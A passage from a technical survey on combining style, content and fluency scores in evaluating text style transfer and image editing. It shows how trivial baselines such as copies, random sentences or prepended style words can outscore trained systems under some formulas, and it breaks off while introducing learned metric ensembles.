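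These calculations combine averages over a whole test set. Combining the scores for each output first, then averaging, can give different results. Fu and colleagues decided against using a single number. They considered F1 plausible but not ideal, because style matters more in some applications and content matters more in others.

### Scores with different ranges

Pang calls the geometric mean of style accuracy and content similarity, which an earlier paper on sentiment had used, an arbitrary choice. The geometric mean treats equal percentage changes as equally important. UNDP counts this as an advantage, since a 1% fall in any dimension has the same effect on the index. But scores for generated text can have very different ranges. In Pang's example, style accuracy varies between 0.4 and 0.6 across the systems tested on one dataset and between 0.8 and 0.9 on another, so the same percentage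 change doesn't mean the same thing on both.

On Fu and colleagues' titles, the style-embedding system's content score is 7% higher than the multi-decoder's on the original scale and 28% higher after subtracting the floor. Each system's outputs are the same in both comparisons, so the percentage changes only because zero has moved.

The objection applies more to the zero point than to the width of the range. If an evaluator multiplies every content score by 10, every geometric mean grows by the same factor, $\sqrt{10}$, and the ranking stays the same, but subtracting a constant from every content score can change the ranking. Under the arithmetic mean, multiplying the content scores can change the ranking, while subtracting a constant from all of them cannot. Either operation can change the ranking under the harmonic mean and the minimum. The arithmetic mean, harmonic mean and minimum therefore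 need scores on comparable scales.

#### Subtracting learned thresholds

Pang's remedy keeps the geometric mean but subtracts a threshold from each score first. The formula comes from earlier work by Pang and Gimpel:

$$G = \Big([100\,A - t_1]_+ \cdot [100\,B - t_2]_+ \cdot \min\big\{[t_3 - C]_+,\ [C - t_4]_+\big\}\Big)^{1/3}$$

Here $A$ is style accuracy, $B$ is content similarity, $C$ is perplexity, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the two-sided perplexity penalty described earlier.

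Pang and Gimpel learned the thresholds from human preferences. They showed annotators 300 pairs of rewritten sentences and asked which was better. For a preferred sentence $y^+$ and a rejected sentence $y^-$, the training procedure minimises

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 - G(y^+) + G(y^-)\big)$$

This loss is zero once the preferred sentence leads by at least one point. The procedure gave $t_1 = 63$, $t_2 = 71$, $t_3 = 97$ and $t_4 = -37$. With these thresholds, the formula agreed with the annotators on 258 of 300 pairs, or 86%. The thresholds were apparently set on the same pairs, which would make this figure slightly too high, although overfitting is limited with only four numbers to fit.

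On Yelp, their baseline system had a style accuracy of 0.818, a similarity of 0.719 and a perplexity of 37.3. Its score is

$$(18.8 \times 0.9 \times 59.7)^{1/3} \approx 10.0$$

Their most elaborate system had the same style accuracy, a similarity of 0.805 and a perplexity of 29.0, which gives it a combined score of 22.8. An ordinary geometric mean of style and content would give the two systems 0.77 and 0.81, which looks like a small difference. Human judges saw a large difference, finding that the elaborate system preserved the meaning better in 54.5% of comparisons and the baseline in 2.5%, with ties in the rest.

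The thresholds also give a score of zero to trivial outputs at both ends of the trade-off between style and content. Untransferred Yelp sentences are far below the style threshold of 0.63. The model that Pang and Gimpel tracked during training scores zero after half a pass through the data, when its similarity is too low, and again after seven and a half passes, when its style accuracy is too low. Only the version in between, after 3.3 passes, is above both thresholds, with a style accuracy of 0.72 and a similarity of 0.75. Passing the thresholds doesn't guarantee a good sentence, since even that version rewrote the complaint about the silent host as *the owner that went to to the table and made a smile*.

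Hard thresholds give a system with a similarity of 0.70 the same zero as one that writes about something else entirely. They also magnify small differences just above the threshold. If the baseline's similarity rose from 71.9 to 72.8, its content factor would double and its combined score would rise by 26%, although a 0.9-point difference could easily be noise.

The thresholds may not suit other data either. On Pang and Gimpel's second task, turning Dickens into modern prose and the reverse, four of their eight systems tie with a combined score of 12.8, although one has a similarity of 0.757 and a perplexity of 33.9, and another has 0.794 and 63.2. The combined score hides this trade-off between similarity and perplexity. Pang recommends collecting new preferences and relearning the thresholds for each dataset, and also suggests giving each factor its own exponent so that some count more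 than others.

### Unedited images

In image editing, as in style transfer, the system should make the requested change, such as a new colour for a car, and leave everything else as it was. Returning the image unedited is equivalent to copying the source. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) notes that an unchanged output can preserve a person's identity perfectly while failing the task, so it scores identity preservation and success at the edit separately. The judge's instructions in *Complex-Edit* (2025) use this case as an example, with 0 out of 10 for following the instruction and 10 out of 10 for preservation. In *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), the top rating for consistency requires every object outside the edited area to be identical to the original, a requirement that an unedited image meets automatically.

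#### VIEScore

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, combine two of the formulas above to deal with this. A language model that can read images gives each output several ratings from 0 to 10. For editing, two of them concern the instruction: how well the edit succeeded, and whether the system avoided changing too much. Another two concern how the image looks: whether it seems natural, and whether it is free of visible flaws. The overall score takes the minimum within each group and the geometric mean of the two minimums:

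$$O = \sqrt{\min(\alpha_1, \alpha_2)\cdot\min(\beta_1, \beta_2)}$$

Here the $\alpha$ ratings concern the instruction and the $\beta$ ratings concern how the image looks. Ku and colleagues chose the minimum to stress that an image must meet every criterion.

An unedited photograph might get 0 for success and 10 for everything else. Its overall score is then $\sqrt{0 \times 10} = 0$. If the formula averaged the ratings within each group, the score would be $\sqrt{5 \times 10}$, or about 7.1 out of 10. The geometric mean alone therefore wouldn't stop the trivial output from scoring well, because averaging within the group would already have raised the 0 to a 5.

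The formula relies heavily on the success rating, because the judge sees only the output when it rates naturalness and flaws, and so can't tell from that whether anything has changed. Ku and colleagues had a good reason to withhold the inputs from those ratings. When they also showed GPT-4V the inputs, its correlation with human ratings of visual quality in text-guided editing fell from 0.43 to 0.23.

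The rating for success can also be too low. Ku and colleagues found that their judges often missed small edits and took the two images for identical. A successful small edit could then get 0 overall, because when the formula takes a minimum, one mistaken low rating is enough to bring down the total. In text-guided editing, GPT-4V's overall scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with human ratings, and those from the newer GPT-4o had 0.38, compared with 0.42 among the human raters. Judges have improved a great deal since then, but any error in the lowest rating still affects the total in the same way.

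Later papers use VIEScore in different forms. *UniEdit-I* (2025) reports the semantic, perceptual and overall scores on GEdit-Bench, an editing benchmark that uses VIEScore. *InstructionCrafter* (2026) describes the final score as simply the minimum. *MICo-150K* (2025), which evaluates images composed from several reference pictures, uses a geometric mean for the two ratings of visual quality. For ratings of 9 and 4, the geometric mean is 6, while the original formula gives 4. Readers therefore need to check the formula before comparing VIEScores from different papers.

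#### Capping the other scores

Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *ImgEdit*, use a cap instead. Their judge rates how well the output follows the instruction, the quality of the edit, and the preservation of details, each from 1 to 5. Neither of the last two ratings can exceed the first. According to *Visual Autoregressive Modeling for Instruction-Guided Image Editing* (2025), the official procedure then averages the three ratings.

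The cap would lower an unedited image's ratings from 1, 5 and 5 to 1, 1 and 1, reducing its average from 3.7 to 1. But a low preservation rating doesn't cap the other two. If a system discards the original and draws a new picture that contains the requested change, it might get 5 for following the instruction, 5 for quality and 1 for preservation. These ratings would still average 3.7, while taking their minimum would give a score of 1.

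Weighted sums without a cap are still in use. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) gives 60% of the weight to a score that corresponds to following the instruction and 20% each to two others, apparently preservation and visual quality, then subtracts a penalty of at most one point. If an unedited image scored 1 for following the instruction and 5 on the other two, it would get 2.6 out of 5 before the penalty.

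#### Subtracting the score of the unedited image

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausibility*, combine a strict formula with the removal of a floor. They made 1,740 editing tasks by changing the source code of charts, web pages, slides and vector graphics, so they have the exact image that a correct edit should produce. A program then computes four scores from 0 to 100:

- **Fidelity** measures how much closer the edited area is to the correct result.
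- **Preservation** measures how much of the rest of the image is unchanged.
- **Localization** measures whether the changes are in the right place.
- **Magnitude** measures whether the strength and direction of the change are right.

The floor in this case is the agreement $b$ that the unedited image already has with the correct result inside the edited area. It can be above zero because the comparison tolerates small differences in colour. If $q$ is the output's agreement, fidelity is

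$$F = 100 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{q - b}{1 - b}\right)$$

provided the output passes a check that screens out changes such as noise and blur. If 60% of the area already agrees and the system raises that to 70%, fidelity is $100 \times 0.1/0.4 = 25$. Without the subtraction it would be 70, and the unedited image would get 60 for doing nothing.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four scores, or zero if any of them is zero. An unedited image scores 0, 100, 0 and 0, so its overall score is 0. The arithmetic mean would be 25. The formula also has a large effect on the scores of real systems. FLUX.1-Kontext has the highest average preservation of the eleven editors tested, 91.6, but its average fidelity is 3.8 and its overall score is 8.8. The best editor, GPT-Image-2, has lower preservation, 84.5, but a fidelity of 37.1 and an overall score of 47.1.

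This strictness makes the score less informative about weak systems. Each open-weight model gets an overall score of zero on 53% to 85% of its outputs. Across all models, 87% of the zeros come from outputs that changed the intended area but brought it no closer to the correct result. A chart whose bars turned the wrong shade of blue can therefore get the same zero as a chart the system left unchanged. Wang and colleagues also report the four separate scores, and two of them, localization and magnitude, distinguish these cases.

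## Combining scores for each output or after averaging

Suppose a system produces two outputs. One is a copy of its source, with a style score of 0 and a content score of 1. The other is a random sentence in the target style, with a style score of 1 and a content score of 0. Both outputs are useless, but the style and content scores each average 0.5 across them, so the geometric mean of the averages is also 0.5. If the evaluator multiplies each output's two scores before averaging, the result is 0.

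Averaging each score over the whole test set before combining is called corpus-level combination. Combining the scores of each output before averaging is called per-output combination. For a style score $a$ and a content score $b$, with bars for averages over the test set, the two are related by

$$\overline{ab} = \bar{a}\,\bar{b} + \text{cov}(a,b)$$

The covariance is positive if outputs with good style also tend to preserve content, and negative if outputs tend to have one or the other. In the example it is −0.25, which exactly cancels the product of the averages. A system whose every output scores 0.5 on both style and content has the same averages but a covariance of 0, so its average product is 0.25. Corpus-level combination gives these two systems the same score because it uses only the averages.

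The order matters only for some formulas. The arithmetic mean gives 0.5 in the example either way, so an evaluator who uses it gains nothing by combining scores for each output first.

### A naive system that beat trained ones

Krishna and colleagues surveyed 23 style transfer papers and found only five that combined their scores. Three papers measured absolute quality sentence by sentence, all with human ratings, following the method of Li and colleagues. No paper combined automatic scores sentence by sentence. Four papers had people choose the better of two systems' outputs overall. A mix of copies and random sentences can't easily win such a comparison, but the comparison doesn't produce an absolute score that later papers can compare with.

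Krishna and colleagues built a naive system to show what corpus-level combination allows. It copies its input with probability $p$ and otherwise returns a random sentence from the target style. They tuned $p$ on validation data, which gave 0.4 for formality and 0.5 for Shakespeare. They compared this system with two trained systems, UNMT (based on unsupervised machine translation) and DLSM (a deep latent sequence model), and with their own, STRAP. STRAP first paraphrases the source to remove its style, then rewrites the paraphrase with a model trained on the target style.

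The table shows the formality results, out of 100. Similarity is measured against human references, so the references score 100. The last column, J, is a per-output score explained below.

| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Geometric mean of averages | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Naive mix | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
| UNMT | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
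| DLSM | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 58.5 | 18.6 |
| STRAP | 67.7 | 72.5 | 90.4 | 76.3 | 45.5 |
| Human references | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

On the geometric mean, the naive system narrowly beats both UNMT and DLSM without rewriting any sentences. It wins on fluency, because people wrote everything it returns, while the grammar classifier rejects almost half of the outputs from UNMT and DLSM. With style and similarity alone, the geometric mean would be 48 for the naive system, 62 for UNMT and 61 for DLSM. So the naive system could beat only systems that often wrote bad English, and STRAP scores far higher than it even on this flawed measure.

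The repair that Krishna and colleagues propose is to multiply the three scores of each output and then average over the test set $X$:

$$J = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{ACC}(x)\cdot\text{SIM}(x)\cdot\text{FL}(x)$$

ACC is 1 if the classifier assigns the output to the target style and 0 otherwise. FL is 1 if the grammar classifier accepts the output and 0 otherwise. SIM is a graded similarity score. An output therefore contributes its similarity if it passes both tests and nothing otherwise. A copy usually fails the style test, and a random sentence has low similarity.

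J values are lower than the geometric means partly because J is a product of three numbers, so comparing the last two columns of the table directly would be misleading. Multiplying the three averages gives a figure on the same scale as J, and the difference between the two then comes from whether the scores are multiplied before or after averaging.

| System | Formality, product of averages | Formality, J | Shakespeare, product of averages | Shakespeare, J |
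|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive mix | 20.4 | 7.3 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| UNMT | 20.2 | 20.0 | 13.1 | 14.6 |
| DLSM | 20.0 | 18.6 | 15.3 | 16.3 |
| STRAP | 44.4 | 45.5 | 34.5 | 34.7 |

Combining the scores for each output before averaging cuts the naive system's score by about two thirds and hardly changes the others. The trained systems have mediocre averages because many of their outputs are mediocre or bad, and they don't sacrifice content for style in individual sentences.

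The effect was weaker on the Shakespeare data, where the naive system's geometric mean (51.6) was higher than UNMT's (50.8) but not DLSM's (53.5). Its J was again well below both. Krishna and colleagues also repeated the test with BLEU as the content score. On formality, the naive system again had a higher geometric mean than UNMT and DLSM (44.4 against 39.7 and 42.6) and a much lower J (2.4 against 11.7 and 9.5), so the result doesn't depend on their choice of similarity model.

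#### Human ratings

Krishna and colleagues then replaced the automatic similarity and fluency scores with human judgements. Three annotators labelled each of 150 outputs per system as a grammatical paraphrase of the source, an ungrammatical paraphrase, or no paraphrase. They kept the classifier for style, because untrained annotators may not know what the target style looks like. The table gives the percentage of outputs that had the right style and that the annotators considered grammatical paraphrases.

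| System | Formality | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| UNMT | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| DLSM | 10.0 | 9.3 |
| STRAP | 41.3 | 47.3 |

These ratings support STRAP's large lead but also suggest that the automatic J was too high for the weaker systems. UNMT's automatic J on formality was 20.0, but only about 7% of its outputs were successful by the human standard. An output that is not a paraphrase can still have a similarity of 0.3 or 0.4, which earns partial credit in J.

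The annotators didn't rate the naive system, so this experiment doesn't directly test whether J agrees with people about it. Agreement between annotators was also only slight to moderate, and UNMT and DLSM differ on formality by just four sentences out of 150.

### What J still gets wrong

#### Probabilities instead of decisions

A copied sentence scores 0 on J only if its style score is 0. Suppose the classifier assigns the copy a 30% probability of being in the target style. If J uses the classifier's yes-or-no decision, the copy scores 0. If J uses the probability itself, the copy's similarity of 1 gives it a score of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, the same as a rewrite with a style probability of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.5.

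This happens in practice. The version of J used in competitions on removing toxic language uses a classifier's probability that an output is non-toxic. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) has since revised it. With the earlier version, *SynthDetoxM* (Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues, 2025) reports a J of 0.287 for copying toxic German sentences unchanged, compared with 0.286 for Mistral Nemo, a language model prompted with ten examples. Copies scored only 0.090 in Spanish and 0.048 in Russian. Because a copy has a similarity of 1 and a fluency of at most 1, the classifier must have given the toxic German sentences an average non-toxic probability of at least 0.287.

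#### Partial success

A yes-or-no decision avoids this problem but discards partial success. If a rewrite turns a very informal sentence into a slightly informal one, it scores 0, the same as a copy. Good formal rewrites are often close to the classifier's boundary, so a tiny change in wording can decide whether an output gets its full similarity score or 0. *Exploring Methods for Cross-lingual Text Style Transfer* (2023) makes all three components yes-or-no decisions, so J is the share of outputs that pass every test. This is easy to understand but also gives no credit for near misses on content.

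Scoring the change in style between source and output can capture degrees of success without rewarding copies. Mir and colleagues found that, with both classifiers they tried, their measure of this change agreed better with human ratings than a score for the target style did. Their measure gives a copy exactly 0, so it could replace ACC in the product without a cut-off at 50%.

The all-or-nothing rule affects weak systems most. In another comparison by Krishna and colleagues, the naive system had a J of 8.5 on formality, higher than eight of ten older published systems. Copying alone scored 6.4 and beat seven. When the researchers left out fluency and multiplied only style and similarity, the naive system beat two of the ten.

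The older delete-and-retrieve method of Li and colleagues scored 23.4 without fluency and 4.2 with it, because the grammar classifier accepted only 16.3% of its outputs. A clumsy rewrite on the right topic may be more useful than an unrelated sentence in perfect English, particularly if a person will edit it, but J gives the clumsy rewrite a score of 0. J separated the naive system from UNMT and DLSM, but it can still rank a system that does nothing above systems that attempt a rewrite and produce clumsy text.

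#### Errors that multiply

Every component of J rejects some good outputs. If the style and fluency classifiers each wrongly reject 10% of them, independently, a perfect system loses 19% of its score. Human references also lose points. They scored 83.8 on formality and 70.5 on Shakespeare, even though their similarity was 100 by definition.

The loss also depends on the target style. Krishna and colleagues collected text in eleven styles and ran the grammar classifier on real examples of each. It accepted 96.8% of American prose from 1990 to 2010, 48.2% of sentences by James Joyce and 40.2% of Romantic poetry, so a system whose output was indistinguishable from real Romantic poetry could score no higher than about 40. STRAP's imitations of this poetry passed more often (58.9%), perhaps because they were closer to ordinary English. A system can therefore get a higher J by imitating the style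 less well.

The style test is also harder to pass with eleven styles. Krishna and colleagues noticed that the classifier confused similar styles, such as lyrics and poetry, and an attempt at poetry scores 0 if the classifier labels it as lyrics.

Reporting the human references' J alongside the systems' J makes these effects visible. STRAP's 45.5 on formality is 54% of the references' score, and its 34.7 on Shakespeare is 49%, so its results on the two datasets are closer when measured relative to the references than when compared as raw scores.

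#### Nothing to lose after a failure

Combining scores for each output doesn't penalise a version of the swap that Tikhonov and colleagues described, in which a system runs a style classifier on its own outputs and replaces the rejected ones. An output that fails the style test already scores 0, so replacing it can't lower J, and the replacement gets at least a little credit for similarity.

The published scores allow an estimate of the gain. If copies make up 40% of the naive system's formality outputs and have a similarity of 80.1, its average of 38.9 implies a similarity of about 11 for the random sentences. Since random sentences are usually fluent and in the right style, they would score between 9 and 10 on J on average. STRAP fails the style test on 32.3% of its outputs. Replacing these with random target-style sentences would raise its J by about three points, from 45.5 to 48.5, but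 about a third of its users would get a sentence unrelated to what they wrote.

The gain is larger when the content score has a higher floor. Random titles, which would outscore a trained system on Fu and colleagues' data, would do just as well under per-output combination, because nearly all of them have the right style and a similarity near the floor. Per-output combination fixes only the mixing of different failures, and it does this well only if the content score starts near zero.

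Subtracting the floor or requiring a minimum similarity removes most of the gain. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026), a system for removing toxic language, discards candidate rewrites with a similarity below 0.72 or a fluency below 0.70 before ranking the rest. For evaluation, Wang multiplies the scores for each output, as J does, and specifies that the result is the average of these products, not the product of the average scores. This is useful to specify because different papers can use the same name for either calculation.

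### Scores that exist only for a whole set of texts

Some scores can't be combined per output because they aren't defined for a single output. BLEU, for example, pools its word counts over the whole test set, and the version for single sentences often gives 0. An evaluator who wants to use J may have to change the content score first.

Many papers combine the averages. *Replacing Language Model for Style Transfer* (2022) reports the geometric mean of style accuracy, BLEU against the source and BLEU against references. It also takes the geometric mean of human ratings for style, content and fluency, each from 1 to 5. Because the lowest rating is 1 rather than 0, a copy of the source rated 1 for style and 5 for content and fluency would get 2.9 even if the evaluator combined the ratings for each output.

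In authorship transfer, where a system imitates a particular writer from a few samples, there is a better reason to score texts together. A single sentence often contains too little evidence of who wrote it. Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *HyperStyler*, follow earlier work and measure how far a set of rewritten texts moves away from the source author's style (AWAY) and towards the target author's (TOWARDS). They combine these with a score for preserved meaning (SIM):

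$$\text{JOINT} = \sqrt{\sqrt{\text{TOWARDS}\cdot\text{AWAY}}\cdot\text{SIM}}$$

Since the style scores are computed over the whole set of outputs, some outputs could match the target style while others preserve the meaning. Suppose a system copied half of its sources, returned real sentences by the target author for the rest, and earned 0.5 on all three scores. Its JOINT would be 0.5, slightly above the 0.485 that the best version of HyperStyler achieved on Reddit posts and below its 0.538 on blogs. The real scores of such a mix could be different, because the style scores needn't change in proportion to the number of copied texts. But this baseline is easy to run, and without it a reader can't tell whether a JOINT of 0.485 is better than the mix would score.

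An evaluator can also report the meaning score of each text in the set, or the fraction of texts that score below some minimum. The mix would then stand out because half of its texts would share almost no meaning with their sources.

### Attaching style words to a copy

The naive system fails on J because no single output does well on everything. *Expertise Style Transfer* (Cao, Shui and colleagues, 2020) describes a trick that doesn't have this weakness. The system puts a few words typical of the target style in front of the source and changes nothing else. Each output then scores well on style because of the added words, and on content because the rest is copied from the source.

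They came across it while testing systems that rewrite medical text for laypeople or for experts. Their data came from the consumer and professional versions of the Merck Manuals, and doctors matched sentences with the same meaning to make a test set. In one experiment, they added a component to an existing model to read the definitions of medical terms, hoping the model would learn to explain them. Its style accuracy rose above 90%, about the level of the human references, and its BLEU was around 20. But the model had only learned to add the word *doctors* to layman sentences and *eg* to expert ones, and it left nearly all the other words unchanged.

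Adding words can raise the style score because a classifier adds up evidence from the whole sentence. In the logistic regression described earlier, suppose the weights of the source's words add up to −3, which gives a probability of 5% for the target style. Adding one word with a weight of 5 raises the sum to 2 and the probability to 88%. Sources with stronger signs of the original style need more added words.

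One expert sentence in the test set is *Prostate cancer usually progresses slowly and rarely causes symptoms until advanced.* The manual's version for laypeople is *Prostate cancer usually causes no symptoms until it reaches an advanced stage.* The table compares the lay version with two outputs that use the trick. The comparison ignores capital letters and punctuation.

| Output | BLEU against the source |
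|---|---|
| *Doctors* + source | 0.90 |
| *Doctors say* + source | 0.82 |
| Human version for laypeople | 0 |

If all three pass the style and fluency tests, a per-output product with this content score ranks both tricks far above the human version. An embedding similarity would score the human version much better, but it would probably still give a higher score to a sentence that repeats the source almost word for word. For that sentence, the content score is correct because the output does preserve the content, and only the style score is wrong.

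#### When fluency catches the trick

A fluency score can catch the trick if the added words make the sentence ungrammatical. A good grammar classifier should reject *Doctors prostate cancer usually progresses slowly*, and J would then be 0. But it should accept *Doctors say prostate cancer usually progresses slowly*, which is grammatical. Many styles have words that fit in front of almost any sentence, such as *prithee* for Shakespeare or *furthermore* for formal writing. Fluency depends only on the output, so a grammatical addition isn't penalized even if it barely changes the style of the rest of the sentence.

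Perplexity is less reliable still, because it averages over the whole sentence. If a source of 20 tokens has a perplexity of 30, adding one word to which the language model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 raises it only to about 40, assuming the other probabilities stay the same. Adding five such words would raise it to about 96, so perplexity is much better at detecting a long list of style words than a single one.

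The choice of language model can weaken the test further. Cao and colleagues measured perplexity with a model fine-tuned on text in each style. Such a model should assign higher probability than a general model to words typical of the target style, which are the words the trick uses. Cao and colleagues list fluency among the three scores that the trick inflates.

#### Other ways to catch it

The simplification score SARI is a better test, because an output that only adds words to its source earns no credit for deletion, and earns credit for addition only if the references contain the added words. Cao and colleagues found that the two systems that mostly repeated their input scored about 0.22 on SARI, compared with about 0.35 for the system with the best balance of style and content. They consider SARI a good start but still recommend human evaluation. SARI also needs references, while J does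 not if the evaluator measures similarity to the source.

A large language model could judge whether the whole sentence has changed style, instead of looking for a few typical words. But Pauli and colleagues found that a prompted Llama 3 model's ratings of style strength correlated only weakly to moderately with human ratings, at 0.25 to 0.63 across six datasets. Those correlations are too low to rely on the model's ratings without checking them on examples of the trick.

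A simpler check is to count how often each word appears in an output but not in its source. A system that really rewrites medical text will add different words to different sentences, such as *shortness of breath* for *dyspnea*. In the outputs of the model that Cao and colleagues describe, *doctors* and *eg* would be the most common added words by a wide margin.

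## Choosing weights for an application

Most of the formulas above treat style and content as equally important, which is why Fu and colleagues decided against F1. They thought a score weighted for each application would be ideal, but left choosing the weights to future work.

Suppose a forum uses a system to rewrite toxic comments before other people see them. A rewrite can drop a minor point, but it fails if it is still toxic. For a company that rewrites tenancy agreements in plain English, preserving the meaning matters more than changing the style. If *You may not sublet the flat without the landlord's prior written consent* becomes *You can't sublet the flat unless the landlord agrees*, the sentence is easier to read, but a tenant may think a phone call is enough. A stiffer sentence that kept the requirement for prior written consent would be better.

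A weighted score can express these priorities. If style has a weight of $w$ between 0 and 1, and content has the rest, the three means become

$$\text{arithmetic: } wa + (1-w)b \qquad \text{geometric: } a^{w}\,b^{1-w} \qquad \text{harmonic: } \frac{1}{\frac{w}{a} + \frac{1-w}{b}}$$

where $a$ is the style score and $b$ the content score. A weight of 0.5 gives the ordinary versions.

### The case for one fixed score

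The main argument against weights is that they make papers harder to compare. If one paper weights style at 0.7 and another at 0.4, their combined scores measure different things.

A fixed formula also leaves researchers less room to choose weights after seeing the results. In the formality test by Krishna and colleagues, the trained system UNMT scored 78.5 for style and 49.1 for similarity, and their own system, STRAP, scored 67.7 and 72.5. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 62.1 for UNMT and 70.1 for STRAP. With a weight of 0.75 on style, UNMT leads 69.8 to 68.9. Someone who wanted UNMT to win could justify 0.75 by saying that style matters most in their application, and readers couldn't tell whether they chose the weight before or after seeing the results.

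Equal weights are also a choice, and they may not suit any application. Even with fixed weights, a researcher can pick whichever type of mean gives the better result, unless they commit to the whole formula in advance.

The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. A reader comparing papers needs the same formula in each, while a forum choosing a system needs a formula that reflects which faults its users would mind. A paper can report an equal-weight score for comparison and a weighted score for choosing a system, provided it also gives the separate scores.

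### Weights that let trivial outputs win

A weight that is reasonable for an application can still put a trivial output first. The copy baseline in the formality test scored 5.2 for style and 80.1 for similarity. Under the weighted arithmetic mean, it beats UNMT when

$$5.2w + 80.1(1-w) > 78.5w + 49.1(1-w)$$

Collecting terms gives $31.0(1-w) > 73.3w$, so the copy wins when

$$w < \frac{31.0}{31.0 + 73.3} \approx 0.30$$

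Under the weighted geometric mean, the condition is $5.2^{w} \cdot 80.1^{1-w} > 78.5^{w} \cdot 49.1^{1-w}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$(1-w)\ln\frac{80.1}{49.1} > w\ln\frac{78.5}{5.2}$$

The two logarithms are 0.489 and 2.714, so the copy wins when

$$w < \frac{0.489}{0.489 + 2.714} \approx 0.15$$

The tenancy company might well give style a weight of 0.25 because it cares mostly about content. With the arithmetic mean, the copy would then score 61.4 and UNMT 56.5, so the company would choose a system that returns its existing agreements unchanged.

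A high weight on style instead rewards random sentences in the target style. These score about 94.7 for style and 11.4 for similarity, judging by the results for the naive system, which mixes them with copies. The table shows the style weights at which each trivial output beats a trained system.

| Formula | Copy beats UNMT | Random sentence beats UNMT | Copy beats STRAP | Random sentence beats STRAP |
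|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | below 0.30 | above 0.70 | below 0.11 | above 0.69 |
| Geometric | below 0.15 | above 0.89 | below 0.04 | above 0.85 |
| Harmonic | below 0.04 | above 0.97 | below 0.01 | above 0.95 |

The harmonic mean allows the widest range of useful weights, and the arithmetic mean allows the narrowest. Under the arithmetic mean, UNMT comes first only when style's weight is between 0.68 and 0.70. Below that range STRAP scores higher than UNMT, and above it the random sentence does. Under the geometric mean, UNMT comes first between 0.72 and 0.89, which is a usable range for someone who cares mainly about style.

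These limits apply only to these systems and this dataset. An evaluator can compute new limits by scoring both trivial outputs and solving the same inequalities.

#### Weights in a per-output score

Weights work differently in J, the score that multiplies style, similarity and fluency for each output before averaging. A weight in a product is an exponent, and the style and fluency scores in J are either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to any positive power leaves it unchanged, so weighting those two scores has no effect. Only an exponent $k$ on similarity changes the result:

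$$J_k = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{ACC}(x)\cdot\text{SIM}(x)^k\cdot\text{FL}(x)$$

The copy baseline can't score more than 5.2 out of 100 for any positive $k$, because only 5.2% of its outputs pass the style test. A tenancy company can therefore raise $k$ to penalise lost content without rewarding copies.

Lowering $k$ is riskier because similarity stops mattering as $k$ approaches 0. The random sentences then score about 85, while UNMT can't score above its fluency of 52.5. By a rough estimate from the published averages, random sentences overtake UNMT when $k$ falls below about 0.5.

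### Stating the weights in advance

The most direct way to choose a weight is to decide how much content a user would give up for a gain in style. If one point of style is worth three points of content, style should have a weight of 0.75 in the arithmetic mean, since $0.75/0.25 = 3$. With the same weight in the geometric mean, a 1% gain in style offsets about a 3% loss of content.

*Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) describes two ways to find out how much of one quality users would give up for more of another. The paper is about ranking language models by accuracy, speed and size, but the methods also apply to style and content. One method is to ask people how much they would pay for an improvement, such as cutting a model's response time from 200 to 100 milliseconds with everything else unchanged. The other is to record which models people use and find the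 weights that best explain their choices. The second method is harder because companies rarely publish usage figures, and people may choose a model without knowing the alternatives.

A weight is only meaningful together with the scales of the scores. On Fu and colleagues' dataset of paper and news titles, the multi-decoder system scores 0.9915 for style and 0.8335 for content, and the style-embedding system scores 0.596 and 0.8957. With a weight of 0.2 on style, the multi-decoder system has the higher arithmetic mean, 0.87 against 0.84. If the evaluator first subtracts the content score's floor of 0.609 and rescales the rest, the style-embedding system leads by 0.71 to 0.66. Rescaling stretches the differences in content, so the same weight of 0.8 gives content more influence. An evaluator should therefore fix the scales before choosing the weights.

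Researchers can also report the weight at which the ranking changes, as in "STRAP beats UNMT on the geometric mean unless style's weight is above 0.72." Readers with different priorities can then check whether the result holds for them, and the researchers have no single weight to choose after seeing the results.

### Learning weights from human preferences

People often find it easier to say which of two rewrites is better than to put a number on the importance of style. Pang and Gimpel used such comparisons to set the thresholds that their combined score subtracts from each component before taking the geometric mean. They offer their values as one example and expect users to adjust the balance, since some tasks need more content preservation than others.

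Pang considers using either one set of values for every dataset or a separate set for each, and prefers the latter. For a universal score, researchers would collect a few hundred pairs of outputs from good and bad systems on a range of tasks, with both outputs in a pair rewriting the same source. For a specific score, they would collect pairs only from the dataset they want to evaluate. A specific score should be more accurate for that task, but every new dataset needs new judgments, and the scores can't be compared across datasets.

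The exponents that Pang suggests adding to the formula work as weights. Researchers could also train a small neural network to combine the scores, or fit several formulas and keep the one that agrees most often with the human choices. Choosing among several formulas requires a separate set of pairs for the final test, because the best one will have won partly by luck. With 300 pairs and agreement of about 86%, the standard error is two percentage points, so a small lead could be due to chance.

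Learned weights also reflect the judgment of the annotators whose preferences they were learned from. Annotators who see two rewrites of a tenancy clause may prefer the smoother one, while a lawyer would notice that it drops the word *written*. If the annotators are not the eventual users, they need to know what the rewrite is for.

The choice of systems also matters. Pang and Gimpel tested their score on sentences from four systems with almost the same style accuracy, between 0.805 and 0.818 on Yelp and between 0.692 and 0.706 on literature. Individual sentences still differed in style, but the test included no copy baseline and no system that sacrificed much style for content. Adding copies and random target-style sentences to the pairs would take little work, and the learned formula would then have to rank them low.

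### Learned ensembles

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025) learned weights for combining several metrics of the same property. They had human ratings of sentiment transfer in English, Hindi and Bengali, and of toxicity removal in English and Hindi. The rewrites came from three large language models and some smaller fine-tuned ones.

They built two kinds of ensemble, each a weighted geometric mean of three metrics:

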